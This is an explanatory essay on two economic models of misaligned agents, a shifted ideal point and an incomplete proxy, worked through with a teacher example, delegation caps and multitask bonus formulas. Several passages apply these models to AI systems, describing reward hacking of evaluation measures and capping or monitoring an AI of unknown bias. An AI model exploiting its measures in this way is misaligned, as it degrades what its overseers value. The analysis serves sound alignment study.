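# Two models of a misaligned agent: a shifted ideal point and a proxy that omits part of what matters

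## Two ways an agent's goal can differ from its principal's

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to advise it or act for it, and the two do not want exactly the same thing. Patients rely on doctors in this way, shareholders on managers, and legislatures on the agencies that carry out their laws. Many researchers now describe the relation between people and AI systems this way too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), for instance, treats a system with a poorly or incompletely defined objective as a standard case of the "value alignment problem", one that economists, lawyers and political scientists would call a principal–agent problem.

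An exact model of a misaligned agent has to specify how its goal differs from the principal's. Economists who study delegation usually assume the agent's goal is the principal's, shifted a fixed distance in one direction. Economists who study incentives, and many AI researchers, instead assume the agent pursues only some of the things the principal values.

### One school, two teachers

When a school hires a teacher, the school is the principal, because its interests are the ones that count in the analysis, and the teacher is the agent. Economists use the term "state" for a fact that determines which action is best and that the agent knows better than the principal does. Here, the state is how well the class is keeping up, which the teacher knows and the school's management does not. The action is the amount of homework she sets.

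Suppose the school wants a class that is keeping up to get 30 minutes of homework a night, and a class that has fallen behind to get 60. These are the school's ideal points, the actions it likes best in each state. The teacher values practice slightly more than the school does, so her ideal points are 40 and 70 minutes. The distance between her ideal point and the school's, which is ten minutes for either class, is called her bias, a technical term that doesn't imply prejudice.

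This teacher is a good agent in most respects. When a class falls behind, she wants to add half an hour of homework, just as the school would. There is also a limit to how much she wants to assign, and she would consider three hours far too much for nearly the same reasons as the school.

A teacher's goal can also differ from her school's by leaving out part of what the school values. The school values several things about its pupils' education, namely their test scores, their curiosity and how well they write. Each of these is an attribute, and the school's true utility is its valuation of an outcome with every attribute taken into account. But the school has a good measure only of test scores, and it judges the teacher on those alone. If she responds by caring only about scores at work, then test scores are her proxy, the objective she actually maximises. Curiosity is an omitted attribute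 because it counts in the school's true utility but not in her proxy.

The teacher who maximises test scores has nothing against curiosity, and she would hold lively discussions every day if they raised scores. But when discussion and test drill compete for the same hour, she will give up any amount of curiosity for one more point on the test. Unlike the teacher with the homework bias, who would stop at 40 minutes, she keeps cutting discussion until none remains or further drill no longer helps the scores.

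The two models differ in the shape of the disagreement, not in where the misalignment comes from. One teacher brought her taste with her and the other acquired her goal from how the school judged her, but each could have come to her goal the other way. A small bonus for every extra page of homework could push a teacher who agreed with the school ten minutes past the school's ideal point, and some teachers care only about exam results even without a bonus.

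### Asking the agent or letting it decide

The school can use what the homework teacher knows either by asking her about the class and then setting the homework itself, or by letting her set it. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between a loss of information and a loss of control.

If the school asks the teacher how far behind a class is and then sets the homework itself, it doesn't get precise information. She wants more homework than the school does, and the school will set more if it believes the class is further behind, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The school knows this and discounts what she tells it, so precise reports stop being credible. Letting her decide makes the amount of homework follow what each class needs, but the school gives up control and every class gets ten minutes too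 many.

The school also has options between these. Under full discretion, the teacher may set any amount she can. The school could instead cap the amount at 60 minutes. A class that has fallen behind would then get exactly what the school wants for it, and a class that is keeping up would still get 40 minutes. But if some class needed 80 minutes, the cap would prevent the teacher from setting that much. Firms use similar rules. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, point to companies in which division managers decide on investments below a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones.

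The school never pays the teacher to set less homework. Delegation theorists usually rule out such payments because, in many relationships, payments that depend on the decision are difficult or impossible to arrange. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, give the examples of a public regulator that can only accept or reject a private firm's proposal, and of investors whose financial adviser has no contractual stake in their returns. The principal can therefore only listen, permit and forbid. In incentive theory, by contrast, the principal can pay for performance and must decide which performance to reward.

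### From Holmström to Dessein

The study of delegation in this form goes back to Bengt Holmström's doctoral dissertation of the late 1970s and a chapter he published in 1984. In his model, the principal chooses which actions to permit, and the agent, who has seen the state, picks one of them. Accounts of his results differ slightly. Hajiaghayi and Shin credit him with conditions under which a single unbroken range of actions is the best set to permit. Alonso and Matouschek write that he considered only such ranges, and proved that a best one exists without working out what it is. His finding that the agent should get more discretion as its preferences come closer to the principal's has stayed central.

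Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a principal that, unlike Holmström's, cannot make a binding promise about which actions it will allow. An informed sender gives advice, and the receiver then does whatever seems best given that advice. They found that the sender in effect divides the possible states into blocks and reports only which block contains the true state. The teacher can credibly tell the school that the class is "behind", but not that it is exactly eleven days behind. Under some further assumptions, the advice is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

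Advice and authority are closely related. Holmström observed, as Alonso and Matouschek recount, that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking the agent for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. Delegation differs from advice in that this promise is binding.

Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that the principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. For example, a bias of ten minutes is small if a school's classes might need anything from no homework to two hours of it, but large if every class needs between 30 and 35 minutes. The intuition, according to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, is that the distortion in the agent's advice is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in the decisions the agent would make.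 They also stress that the result depends on both parties knowing the bias. If the size or direction of the disagreement depends on something that only the agent observes, either option can be better.

The agent in these models has changed little. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a local manager who knows the market better than headquarters does and prefers larger investments, perhaps because he wants to run a bigger business. In the paper's main model, his preferred investment exceeds that of headquarters by the same amount in every state, and neither side pays the other. The paper adds a principal who has no idea how likely the various states are. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), most work in this tradition also treats both the action and the state as positions on a single line, such as minutes of homework. It is not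 obvious how such a model could represent a teacher who sacrifices curiosity for test scores.

### From Kerr to AI objectives

The other line of work began with anecdotes. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 essay, Kerr (1995) collected cases in which organisations paid for one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much, so new employees soon picked up the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company cared about errors in both directions, but its proxy left out overpayment.

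Some of Kerr's evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports that court-appointed psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent, and that 570 of the 598 proceedings begun and completed there in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. These figures fit his thesis but don't prove it, since people presumably start most such proceedings when they see good grounds. His account of causes has lasted better. He argues that managers like simple numerical standards and that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. He also raises the possibility of hypocrisy, where the people who set the rewards are sometimes getting what they really want, whatever they claim to hope for. In that case the supposed proxy is closer to their true utility than their stated goals are.

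Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave this line of work its formal theory, which makes Holmström an early contributor to both traditions. Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the narrow basics that standardised exams cover. Holmström and Milgrom argued that pay affects how agents divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. A fixed wage with no bonus can therefore be the best contract when important parts of the job are hard to measure. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. She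 raised the scores without teaching even the skills the tests were meant to measure, which goes further than neglecting the skills they leave out.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the argument to AI. A complete contract is an enforceable agreement that aligns an agent perfectly by fixing its reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that almost nobody can write one. People cannot foresee every contingency, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot enforce terms that depend on things they cannot verify. A reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each of an AI system's actions in each situation, has gaps for similar reasons. Its designers cannot think of everything, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to put some human values into a form a machine can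 learn from. A designer who asks a robot to get coffee also expects other things of it, such as not harming the people in the break room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for a lasting gap between the system's objective and their own.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see one large difference between human agents and AI systems. A human agent arrives with her own goals, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal, which ought to make the problem easier. But human contracts also rely on norms they don't state. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. She walks round the vase because of law, custom and her own sense of shame. A robot with the same contract as its reward function knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell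 and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can read and respond to such norms. This is an argument by analogy, with no theorem or experiment behind it, and the robot is much cruder than a current language model, which can explain why one should not break vases. But being able to state a norm does not put it into the system's objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes the difficulty of translating complex human values into a reward function as a central obstacle for language models.

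Researchers now apply both models to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses Holmström and Milgrom's multitask theory to explain why AI systems exploit the measures people use to evaluate them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) contains a model in the style of delegation theory, in which the user's loss from handing a decision to the AI grows with the distance between her tastes and what the system does. A user who underestimates that distance delegates decisions she should make herself.

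Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that the classic delegation models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. A person who uses an AI system may also not know whether its goal is shifted from hers or omits something she values. If the goal is shifted, she can treat the system much as the school treats the homework teacher, by discounting its advice somewhat, capping what it may spend, and otherwise leaving it to work. If the goal omits something she values, she has no fixed distance to correct for, and under some conditions, which AI researchers have made precise, her true utility can fall without limit.

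## The shifted ideal point: a small, fixed disagreement

In the homework example, a single number, ten minutes, described the whole disagreement between the teacher and her school. The standard model of delegation also describes the disagreement with one number. The state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. Someone then chooses an action a, also a number. The principal's payoff is −(a − θ)², so her ideal point is θ, and a miss of 0.2 reduces her payoff four times as much as a miss of 0.1. The agent's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so its ideal point is θ + b. The bias b is positive and the same in every state, and both parties know its value.

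If a class may need anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes of homework a night, and we count 100 minutes as 1, then the teacher's ten extra minutes make b = 0.1.

Commission can give an adviser a constant bias. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies the model to financial advisers, who want to give good advice because it brings clients back, but also earn commission, typically a percentage of the money invested. Suppose the client ought to invest θ, and the adviser's payoff when the client invests a is −(a − θ)² + ka, where k is the rate of commission. The adviser's payoff is highest at a = θ + k/2. The commission therefore shifts the adviser's ideal point by k/2 whatever the client's circumstances, and without it the two would agree completely.

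### Discretion, guesswork and caps

Under full discretion, the agent always takes the action θ + b, so the action differs from the principal's ideal point by b in every state. She loses b², which is 0.01 in the teacher's case.

If the principal decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, 1/2. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating to the agent gives the same loss when b = 1/(2√3), about 0.29. So a school that knows nothing about its classes would do better to let a teacher add 28 minutes to every assignment than to set 50 minutes for everyone.

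A cap lies between these. If the cap is c, the agent takes θ + b when that is below c and takes c otherwise, so the cap binds in states above c − b. In those states, raising the cap slightly helps the principal if she wants more than c and hurts her if she wants less. The best cap balances these effects, so c equals the average of θ over the states where it binds. Those states run from c − b to 1, so their average is (c − b + 1)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b.

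In states below 1 − 2b, the agent is free to choose the action it prefers, and the principal loses b² as before. In the remaining states, which span a length of 2b, the action stays at the midpoint of that range, and her average loss is (2b)²/12 = b²/3. Weighting each loss by the length of its range gives an overall average loss of (1 − 2b)b² + 2b·b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

The formula holds for biases up to 1/2. At 1/2, the cap binds in every state, so the agent has no freedom. For larger biases, the principal can do no better than to fix the action at 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/12.

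The best cap on the teacher is 90 minutes. Classes that need less than 80 minutes still get ten too many, and all the others get 90. The cap reduces the school's loss by only 13% compared with full discretion. The proportional reduction is 4b/3, so a cap helps more when the bias b is larger.

In this model, no other set of permitted actions does better than the cap. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with characterising the best possible set and showing that it is an unbroken range, and they give the same cap and the same loss. But the answer depends on how likely the different states are, as an example in Jia (2026), *Random Cap*, shows. Translated into homework, the example has classes that need either 40 or 90 minutes, with equal probability, and a teacher who wants ten more in each case. If the school permits only 40 and 90, she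 picks 40 for the first kind of class, since 40 is much closer than 90 to the 50 she would like, and 90 for the second, so the school gets exactly what it wants. No cap can achieve this, and the best one, at 90, leaves the school with an expected loss of 0.005. Jia also shows that permitting only two amounts can still beat any cap when every state is possible, as long as most of the probability lies close to those two states.

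### What the agent can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel showed that a principal who asks for advice but still makes the decision learns only which of several blocks contains the state. In the quadratic model, one can calculate these blocks.

The principal responds to each message with the midpoint of the block it names. At the boundary between two blocks, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise it would prefer to send the other block's message in some states near the boundary. Its ideal point at the boundary is the boundary plus b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each block 4b wider than the one below it.

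With b = 0.1 there are two blocks, 0.3 and 0.7 wide. The teacher can say that a class needs less than 30 minutes or that it needs more, and the school then sets 15 or 65. If a class needs exactly 30, she would like to give it 40, which is 25 minutes away from either option, so she has no reason to lie. She prefers 15 for a class that needs 25, and 65 for one that needs 35.

Blocks that keep widening soon fill the range. N blocks fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so a bias of 1/4 or more leaves a single block, which means no information at all. Two blocks are possible below 1/4, three below 1/12 and four below 1/24. With N blocks, the principal's expected loss is

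1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

She would lose 1/(12N²) if the blocks were all the same width, and the rest of her loss comes from their being unequal. (Ottaviani's draft mistakenly gives the first term as 1/(12N), but correcting it doesn't change his ranking of advice and discretion.) Coarser equilibria always exist too, including one in which the principal ignores everything she hears. Economists usually compare other arrangements with the most informative equilibrium, which is the most favorable case for advice. The existence proof in the 1982 paper contained some incorrect statements, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

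### Dessein's result in numbers

Here are the principal's expected losses for three sizes of bias. Deciding alone costs her 0.083 in every row.

| Bias b | Full discretion | Most informative advice | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 (two blocks) | 0.009 (cap at 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 (two blocks) | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 (one block) | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |

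In the first two rows, discretion beats advice, as Dessein's result implies for a small conflict of interest. The same is true whenever advice contains any information, which requires N to be 2 or more. The loss under advice then exceeds the loss under discretion, b², by 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive for every such N.

At b = 0.3 the order reverses, because a principal who asks for advice is really guessing, and a guess now beats full discretion. Advice is worthless from b = 0.25, where the agent can no longer say anything credible, but discretion still beats a guess until b reaches 0.29. So in this model a principal should never prefer informative advice to full discretion, whatever the agent's bias.

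The loss under advice is largest relative to the loss under discretion when the disagreement is small. At b = 0.01, the agent can distinguish seven blocks, though the top one is still 0.26 wide. The loss is then about 0.0033 under advice and 0.0001 under discretion. The loss under advice is close to b/3 for small b, and the loss under discretion is b².

The agent also prefers having discretion to giving advice. When the agent advises, the resulting actions are right for the principal on average, which makes them b too low on average for the agent. The agent's expected loss is therefore the principal's plus b². The homework teacher's expected loss is 0.041 when she advises and zero when she decides.

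Dessein's ranking depends on the kind of decision. His result covers more general preferences than the quadratic ones, but it concerns actions that can vary by degrees. According to *Accept or Reject*, informative advice and delegation produce the same outcome when the principal can only approve or reject a project.

Dessein's conclusion also depends on the agent speaking directly to the principal, without noise or an intermediary. In the quadratic model, it is very strong for that case. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) finds that occasional communication errors improve advice for almost every size of bias. Suppose that now and then a random message replaces the agent's, and that nearly all the available messages mean "low". A principal who hears "low" must allow for the chance that the agent really said "high", so she responds with a somewhat higher action than she otherwise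 would. An agent who wants high actions therefore loses less by saying "low" and has less reason to exaggerate. An intermediary can have a similar effect by filtering what gets through. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that advice passed through a senior official with the opposite bias beats delegation for some range of disagreement.

The principal also has to discount the adviser's recommendation properly. Ottaviani considers naive clients, who follow whatever the adviser recommends. If the adviser knows its client is naive, it recommends θ + b, and the client loses b², as if she had handed over the decision. If the adviser can't tell who is naive, and a fraction p of its clients are sophisticated, there is an equilibrium in which it recommends θ + b/(1 − p). With b = 0.1 and half the clients sophisticated, every recommendation is 0.2 too high. The sophisticated clients subtract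 0.2 and learn the state exactly, while the naive ones lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if every client were naive.

### Why the cap wins, and what it requires

The cap has the lowest loss in every row of the table. This is expected, because a principal who can commit to a set of permitted actions can always reproduce the outcome of advice. The school could permit only 15 and 65 minutes, and the teacher would choose between them as she would between her two messages. A cap at 90 does better than permitting only those two options, so it also beats advice.

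Advice is so poor because the principal is free to respond to it however it likes. If the school could promise to give every class ten minutes more than it needs, the teacher would have no reason to exaggerate, and a simple way to make that promise is to let the teacher decide. Dessein found that a weaker promise, in which the principal delegates but keeps a veto, usually serves the principal less well than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

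Arve and Honryo describe one way a cap can fail. In their model, the agent can prove what the state is, and the two parties then bargain and settle on the action θ + wb, where w is the agent's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. In the teacher's case, suppose the cap is 90 minutes and w = 0.5. For a class that needs 95, she would like 105, and by proving the need and bargaining she can get 100 instead of 90. She will do this for every class that needs more than 85. The cap therefore binds only for classes that need less than 85, and the school would like all of these to get less than 90, so it wants a lower cap. With a lower cap, she proves her case more often, which gives the school reason to lower the cap again. This continues until the range of permitted actions shrinks to a single point and every decision is made by bargaining.

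With bargaining, the principal loses (wb)², which is less than she loses with the best cap unless w is high (above about 0.93 when b = 0.1). However, the losses in the cap column hold only if she refuses to reopen the question even when the agent has good evidence that the cap is too low.

### When the principal does not know the bias

So far the principal has known b, but the model also allows her to be uncertain about it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) keeps the quadratic payoffs and the uniform state, and has the principal deploy an AI system whose b she doesn't know. It describes a training process by her beliefs about b afterwards, which are a probability distribution over non-negative values with mean b̄ and variance σ². The system observes the state perfectly, can take any action on the number line, and acts as if it knows its bias.

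Her expected loss under full discretion is the average of b², which equals b̄² + σ², the squared mean bias plus the variance. If she thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so her expected loss is 0.05. It would be 0.04 if she knew that b was 0.2, so uncertainty about the bias raises her expected loss even when her average estimate is correct.

She cannot rely on the system to report its own bias, because she would want a tighter cap for a more biased system, and a more biased system can always claim to be less biased. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permissions can beat a single cap at 1 − √(b̄² + σ²), provided no possible bias is larger than this cap. In the example, the cap is 0.78, slightly tighter than the 0.8 she would choose for a known bias of 0.2, and it reduces her expected loss from 0.05 to 0.033. If she could find out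 which of the two systems she had and cap it accordingly, her expected loss would be 0.031. She can therefore get most of the benefit of control in this example without knowing the bias.

They call a technology more interpretable when it leaves less uncertainty about the bias. With full discretion, reducing σ² lowers the expected loss exactly as much as reducing b̄² by the same amount. This equivalence fails under the best cap, which already restrains the system if its bias turns out to be large, but leaves freedom that a system with a small bias uses well. If her beliefs about the bias are symmetric with a mean above one third, more uncertainty around the same mean lowers the expected loss. At smaller mean biases, a modest increase in uncertainty raises the loss, and interpretability becomes more valuable as alignment improves, because a better-aligned system gets a looser cap and knowing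 its bias matters more when it has more discretion.

Bergemann and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this model. It captures what they call aptness, meaning that the right action depends on the circumstances, and distance, meaning that actions can be more or less wrong and that worse errors do more harm. They also call it "certainly oversimplified" and present it as a way to build intuition before more serious empirical work. The biases in their examples are illustrations, not measurements of real systems. The model also assumes that the person deploying the AI knows its ideal point is shifted from hers and is uncertain only about a single number, b, which is how far it is shifted.

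### When the principal does not know which states are likely

The losses in the table are averages over equally likely states. Several papers from 2026 examine what a principal should do if she doesn't know how likely each state is and judges a rule by its loss in the worst state.

He and colleagues prove that if an ordinary rule, which fixes the set of permitted actions, leaves the agent any influence over the outcome, the principal loses at least b² in some state. A cap at 1 − b is therefore no better than full discretion in the worst case, because it helps her only in the top states and the worst case occurs elsewhere. For biases up to 1/2, she may as well let the agent decide. For larger biases, she should fix the action at 1/2, which limits her loss to 1/4.

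She can do better by randomising which actions she permits, because an action that is always available will be exactly what the biased agent wants in some state. The best rule that He and colleagues find always permits one low default action and never permits actions in a gap just above it. Beyond the gap, it sometimes permits a range of actions with random endpoints. The agent then leaves the default only when the state is high enough to make the jump worthwhile. They compare this with firms that keep a project on its routine budget until it clears a hurdle, then make much larger sums available.

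How much this helps depends heavily on b. At b = 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.166, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed rule. At b = 0.1, the improvement is only about 0.01%. If the agent's bias is small, letting it decide keeps the worst-case loss close to the lowest that any rule can guarantee. The same rule is also optimal for a principal who knows only an upper bound on the bias, provided she designs it for that bound.

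Jia shows that a principal who knows the average state, but not how the states spread around it, should use a simpler lottery, in which she draws a cap at random, announces it, and lets the agent choose freely below it. Any fixed cap does badly under some distribution of states, and randomising limits her loss under all of them. For example, if the agent's ideal points lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, and b is 0.25, her worst-case loss falls from 0.0625 with the best fixed cap to 0.054 with a random one.

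### What the model takes for granted

All of these results depend on assumptions built into the agent's payoff, −(a − θ − b)². The agent has a best action, θ + b, and it stops there, as the homework teacher does. Full discretion can therefore be a sensible choice, because the agent doesn't want to go beyond θ + b even without a cap.

The agent also responds to changes in the state exactly as the principal would. When θ rises by 0.1, both want the action to rise by 0.1. The principal gains from delegating only because of this response, since the action she would otherwise take doesn't vary with the state. An agent that wanted the same action in every state would offer her no benefit to offset its bias.

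The bias b is the same in every state. Authors who keep this assumption mostly explain it as a convenience. Arve and Honryo use a constant bias so that they can concentrate on communication without introducing too many other issues, and He and colleagues write that their simple specification of preferences "keeps the focus on distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how likely the states are. Jia is more critical, regarding quadratic loss as mainly a matter of tractability but calling constant bias "more economically restrictive" and warning that a random cap may stop being optimal without it. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) already relaxes the assumption by letting the bias rise or fall with the state, and has since become part of the paper by He and colleagues. The reasons for keeping b constant concern what makes the mathematics manageable and are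 not evidence that real disagreements have this form.

The bias b does not depend on the agent's reach, the set of outcomes it can bring about. If the school also gave the teacher control of weekends and holidays, so that she could set ten times as much homework, she would still set ten minutes too much. The AI system in the example with an uncertain bias can take any action on the number line, and its principal still expects to lose only b̄² + σ².

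## Multitask incentives: what happens to work that is not measured

Unlike the homework teacher, the teacher who cares only about test scores has no ideal point at which she would stop. In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, which they illustrated with her case, the school's choice of how strongly to reward the scores and the teacher's fatigue limit the damage instead.

### Why a bonus draws attention away

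Suppose the teacher spends a₁ hours a day on the basic skills in the test and a₂ hours on everything else the school values, which we'll call curiosity. The school sees a test result equal to a₁ plus random noise, and nothing that depends on a₂. It pays her a salary plus a bonus of w for each point of the result.

Holmström and Milgrom assume the agent's personal cost of working depends only on the total, a₁ + a₂, so an hour of drill tires the teacher as much as an hour of discussion. They also assume she likes working up to a point. Say she is happiest with a six-hour day, and her personal cost of working t hours is (t − 6)²/2.

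On a salary alone, she works six hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she is willing to divide them as the school asks. Now the school adds a small bonus. Moving an hour from discussion to drill earns her w without lengthening her day, so she keeps moving hours until no discussion is left. She then lengthens the day until the burden of a little more work equals the bonus it earns, which happens at 6 + w hours.

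Any positive bonus therefore takes all her attention away from curiosity, and its size affects only how long she works. Suppose the outcome is worth √(a₁a₂) to the school. With a fixed salary, she spends three hours on drill and three on curiosity, which gives a value of 3. With a bonus of 0.5, she spends six and a half hours on drill and none on curiosity, so the value is zero.

### When a fixed wage is best

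The salary can divide the gains between the two parties in any proportion, so the best contract is the one with the largest surplus. This is the value to the principal minus the agent's personal cost and minus, if the agent dislikes risk, a charge for the uncertainty that noise adds to its pay. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is exactly zero under these conditions:

- The agent's cost depends only on its total attention, and is lowest at some positive amount of work, so the agent does some work without a bonus.
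- When the agent is indifferent between ways of dividing its attention, it follows the principal's wishes.
- The principal can measure one task, perhaps with noise, and cannot measure the other at all.
- Both tasks are valuable and the unmeasured one is essential, so that without it the outcome is worth nothing.
- Pay is a salary plus a fixed rate for each unit of the measure.

Earlier theory held that employers keep bonuses small because bonuses expose employees to risk. In this model, a bonus does harm even if the teacher doesn't mind risk and the test measures basic skills perfectly. A negative rate, which cuts her pay as scores rise, doesn't help either, because she would stop teaching the tested skills, and the school could have asked her to do that on a fixed salary.

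The result depends heavily on the agent doing some work without a bonus. Models with a single task usually assume that the agent does none, because the assumption doesn't affect their answers, but it matters when there are several tasks. If the teacher did nothing on a fixed salary, the school would have no reason to employ her on those terms.

The amount of unpaid work also matters when the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential. Suppose the outcome is worth 2√a₁ + 2√a₂. With a teacher who gives six hours on a salary, the salary yields a surplus of 6.93 and a bonus yields at most 4.98. But if the teacher would give only a quarter of an hour, the salary yields 1.41 and the best bonus 1.74, so the school does better to pay for drill and give up on curiosity.

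Holmström and Milgrom's main example is home renovation. Homeowners' contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are often used in commercial construction. They argue that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed would lose courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. They concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

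Tasks need not compete this fiercely. Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for cases in which the agent does some of both tasks:

w = (V₁ − dV₂)/(1 + R).

V₁ is the value to the principal of a little more of the measured task, and V₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured task. The number d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. R accounts for risk and is zero if the agent doesn't mind risk or the measure is exact. If an hour of either task is worth 1 and an hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion, the best rate is 0.5, ignoring risk. With the same displacement, the best rate is negative if discussion is worth more than twice as much as drill, even though drill is valuable. When the two tasks make each other easier, d is negative and the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

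A principal can also change the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that it should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Or it can give the agent a stake in what the measure omits. At the time they wrote, fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically got no bonus on sales or profits. The franchisee also owns the store's long-term value, so a strong incentive to sell today doesn't make her neglect it.

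Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, adds a remedy that combines the two kinds of misalignment. In his model, firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards whatever is hard to measure, and then to reward measurable results strongly. Because of those preferences, the managers don't neglect what the contract leaves out. Chaigneau uses this to explain why some companies that profess environmental and social goals put little weight on them in executive pay but hire chief executives who care about them.

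### The angle between the measure and the value

A principal also needs to know how much an imperfect measure is worth. Baker (1992) found that bonuses should be weaker when the measure leads an agent to misdirect its effort. Feltham and Xie (1994) derived the surplus when there are several tasks, and Baker (2002) expressed the result geometrically. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version with a risk-neutral agent.

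The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the vector a lists these amounts. The outcome is worth f·a to the principal, where f lists the value of a unit of effort on each task and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The measure is g·a, where g lists how much a unit of effort on each task raises it. Both may also include random noise that averages to zero. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared amounts, and the bonus rate is again w.

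The agent maximises w(g·a) − |a|²/2, so it chooses a = wg. The direction of its effort depends only on the measure, and the bonus rate determines how far it goes in that direction. Substituting this into the surplus, f·a − |a|²/2, gives

w(f·g) − w²|g|²/2,

which is largest at w = f·g/|g|². The surplus is then (f·g)²/(2|g|²).

If the principal could dictate the effort, she would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing the surplus under the incentive contract by this amount gives (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²), the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. The squared form comes from *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006). Baker had used the cosine itself.

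For example, a school may value test skills and curiosity equally, so f = (1, 1), but use a test that measures only the skills, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1. The teacher puts one unit of effort into test skills and none into curiosity. Her effort is worth 1 to the school and costs her 0.5, whereas one unit of each would have been worth 2 at a cost of 1. The surplus is therefore 0.5 instead of 1, and this ratio of one half is the squared cosine of the 45-degree angle between f and g.

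The more the measure omits of what the principal values, the smaller her share of the best possible surplus. If she values ten things equally and measures three of them, she gets 30% of it. Counting something worthless can do as much harm as leaving out something valuable. If the school cares only about skills, but exam tricks raise the score just as much, the best rate is one half and the school again loses half of the surplus.

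The length of g doesn't matter, because a principal can offset a very sensitive measure with a lower bonus rate. Correlation with value doesn't make a measure good either. In Gibbons's example, a company's accounting profits and share price rise and fall together with the business cycle, but profits reflect only short-run actions, so a bonus based on them gives managers no reason to look after the long run.

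If a measure is at right angles to the value, the best rate on it is zero. A principal who chooses the best rate therefore never does worse than one who pays no bonus. A badly chosen rate can do worse, because the surplus falls back to zero at twice the best rate and is negative beyond that. In the example, a rate of 3 makes the teacher do three units of drill, which are worth 3 and cost her 4.5.

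In this version of the model, drilling doesn't make discussion harder because, as Gibbons points out, the cost function rules out competition between tasks. Budde points out that economists chose this function only for mathematical convenience, and generalises the model to allow such competition. In the example, suppose effort is measured from what the teacher would do without a bonus, and her cost is (a₁² + a₂²)/2 + da₁a₂, where d is again how much of one task the other displaces. The best rate is then 1 − d, and the share of the surplus that remains is (1 − d)/2.

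When d is 0.5, the school keeps only a quarter of the surplus, and the bonus makes the teacher work less on curiosity than she would on a fixed wage. As d approaches 1, the tasks become perfect substitutes and the best bonus rate falls to zero, leaving only the fixed wage. When d is −0.5, each task makes the other easier, and the school keeps three quarters of the surplus.

*Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) shows that the result also depends on the agent's abilities. If the tasks don't interact but discussion is three times as hard for the teacher as drill, the test-score bonus achieves three quarters of the best possible surplus instead of half, because the school would want little discussion from her anyway.

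### What happens in factories and schools

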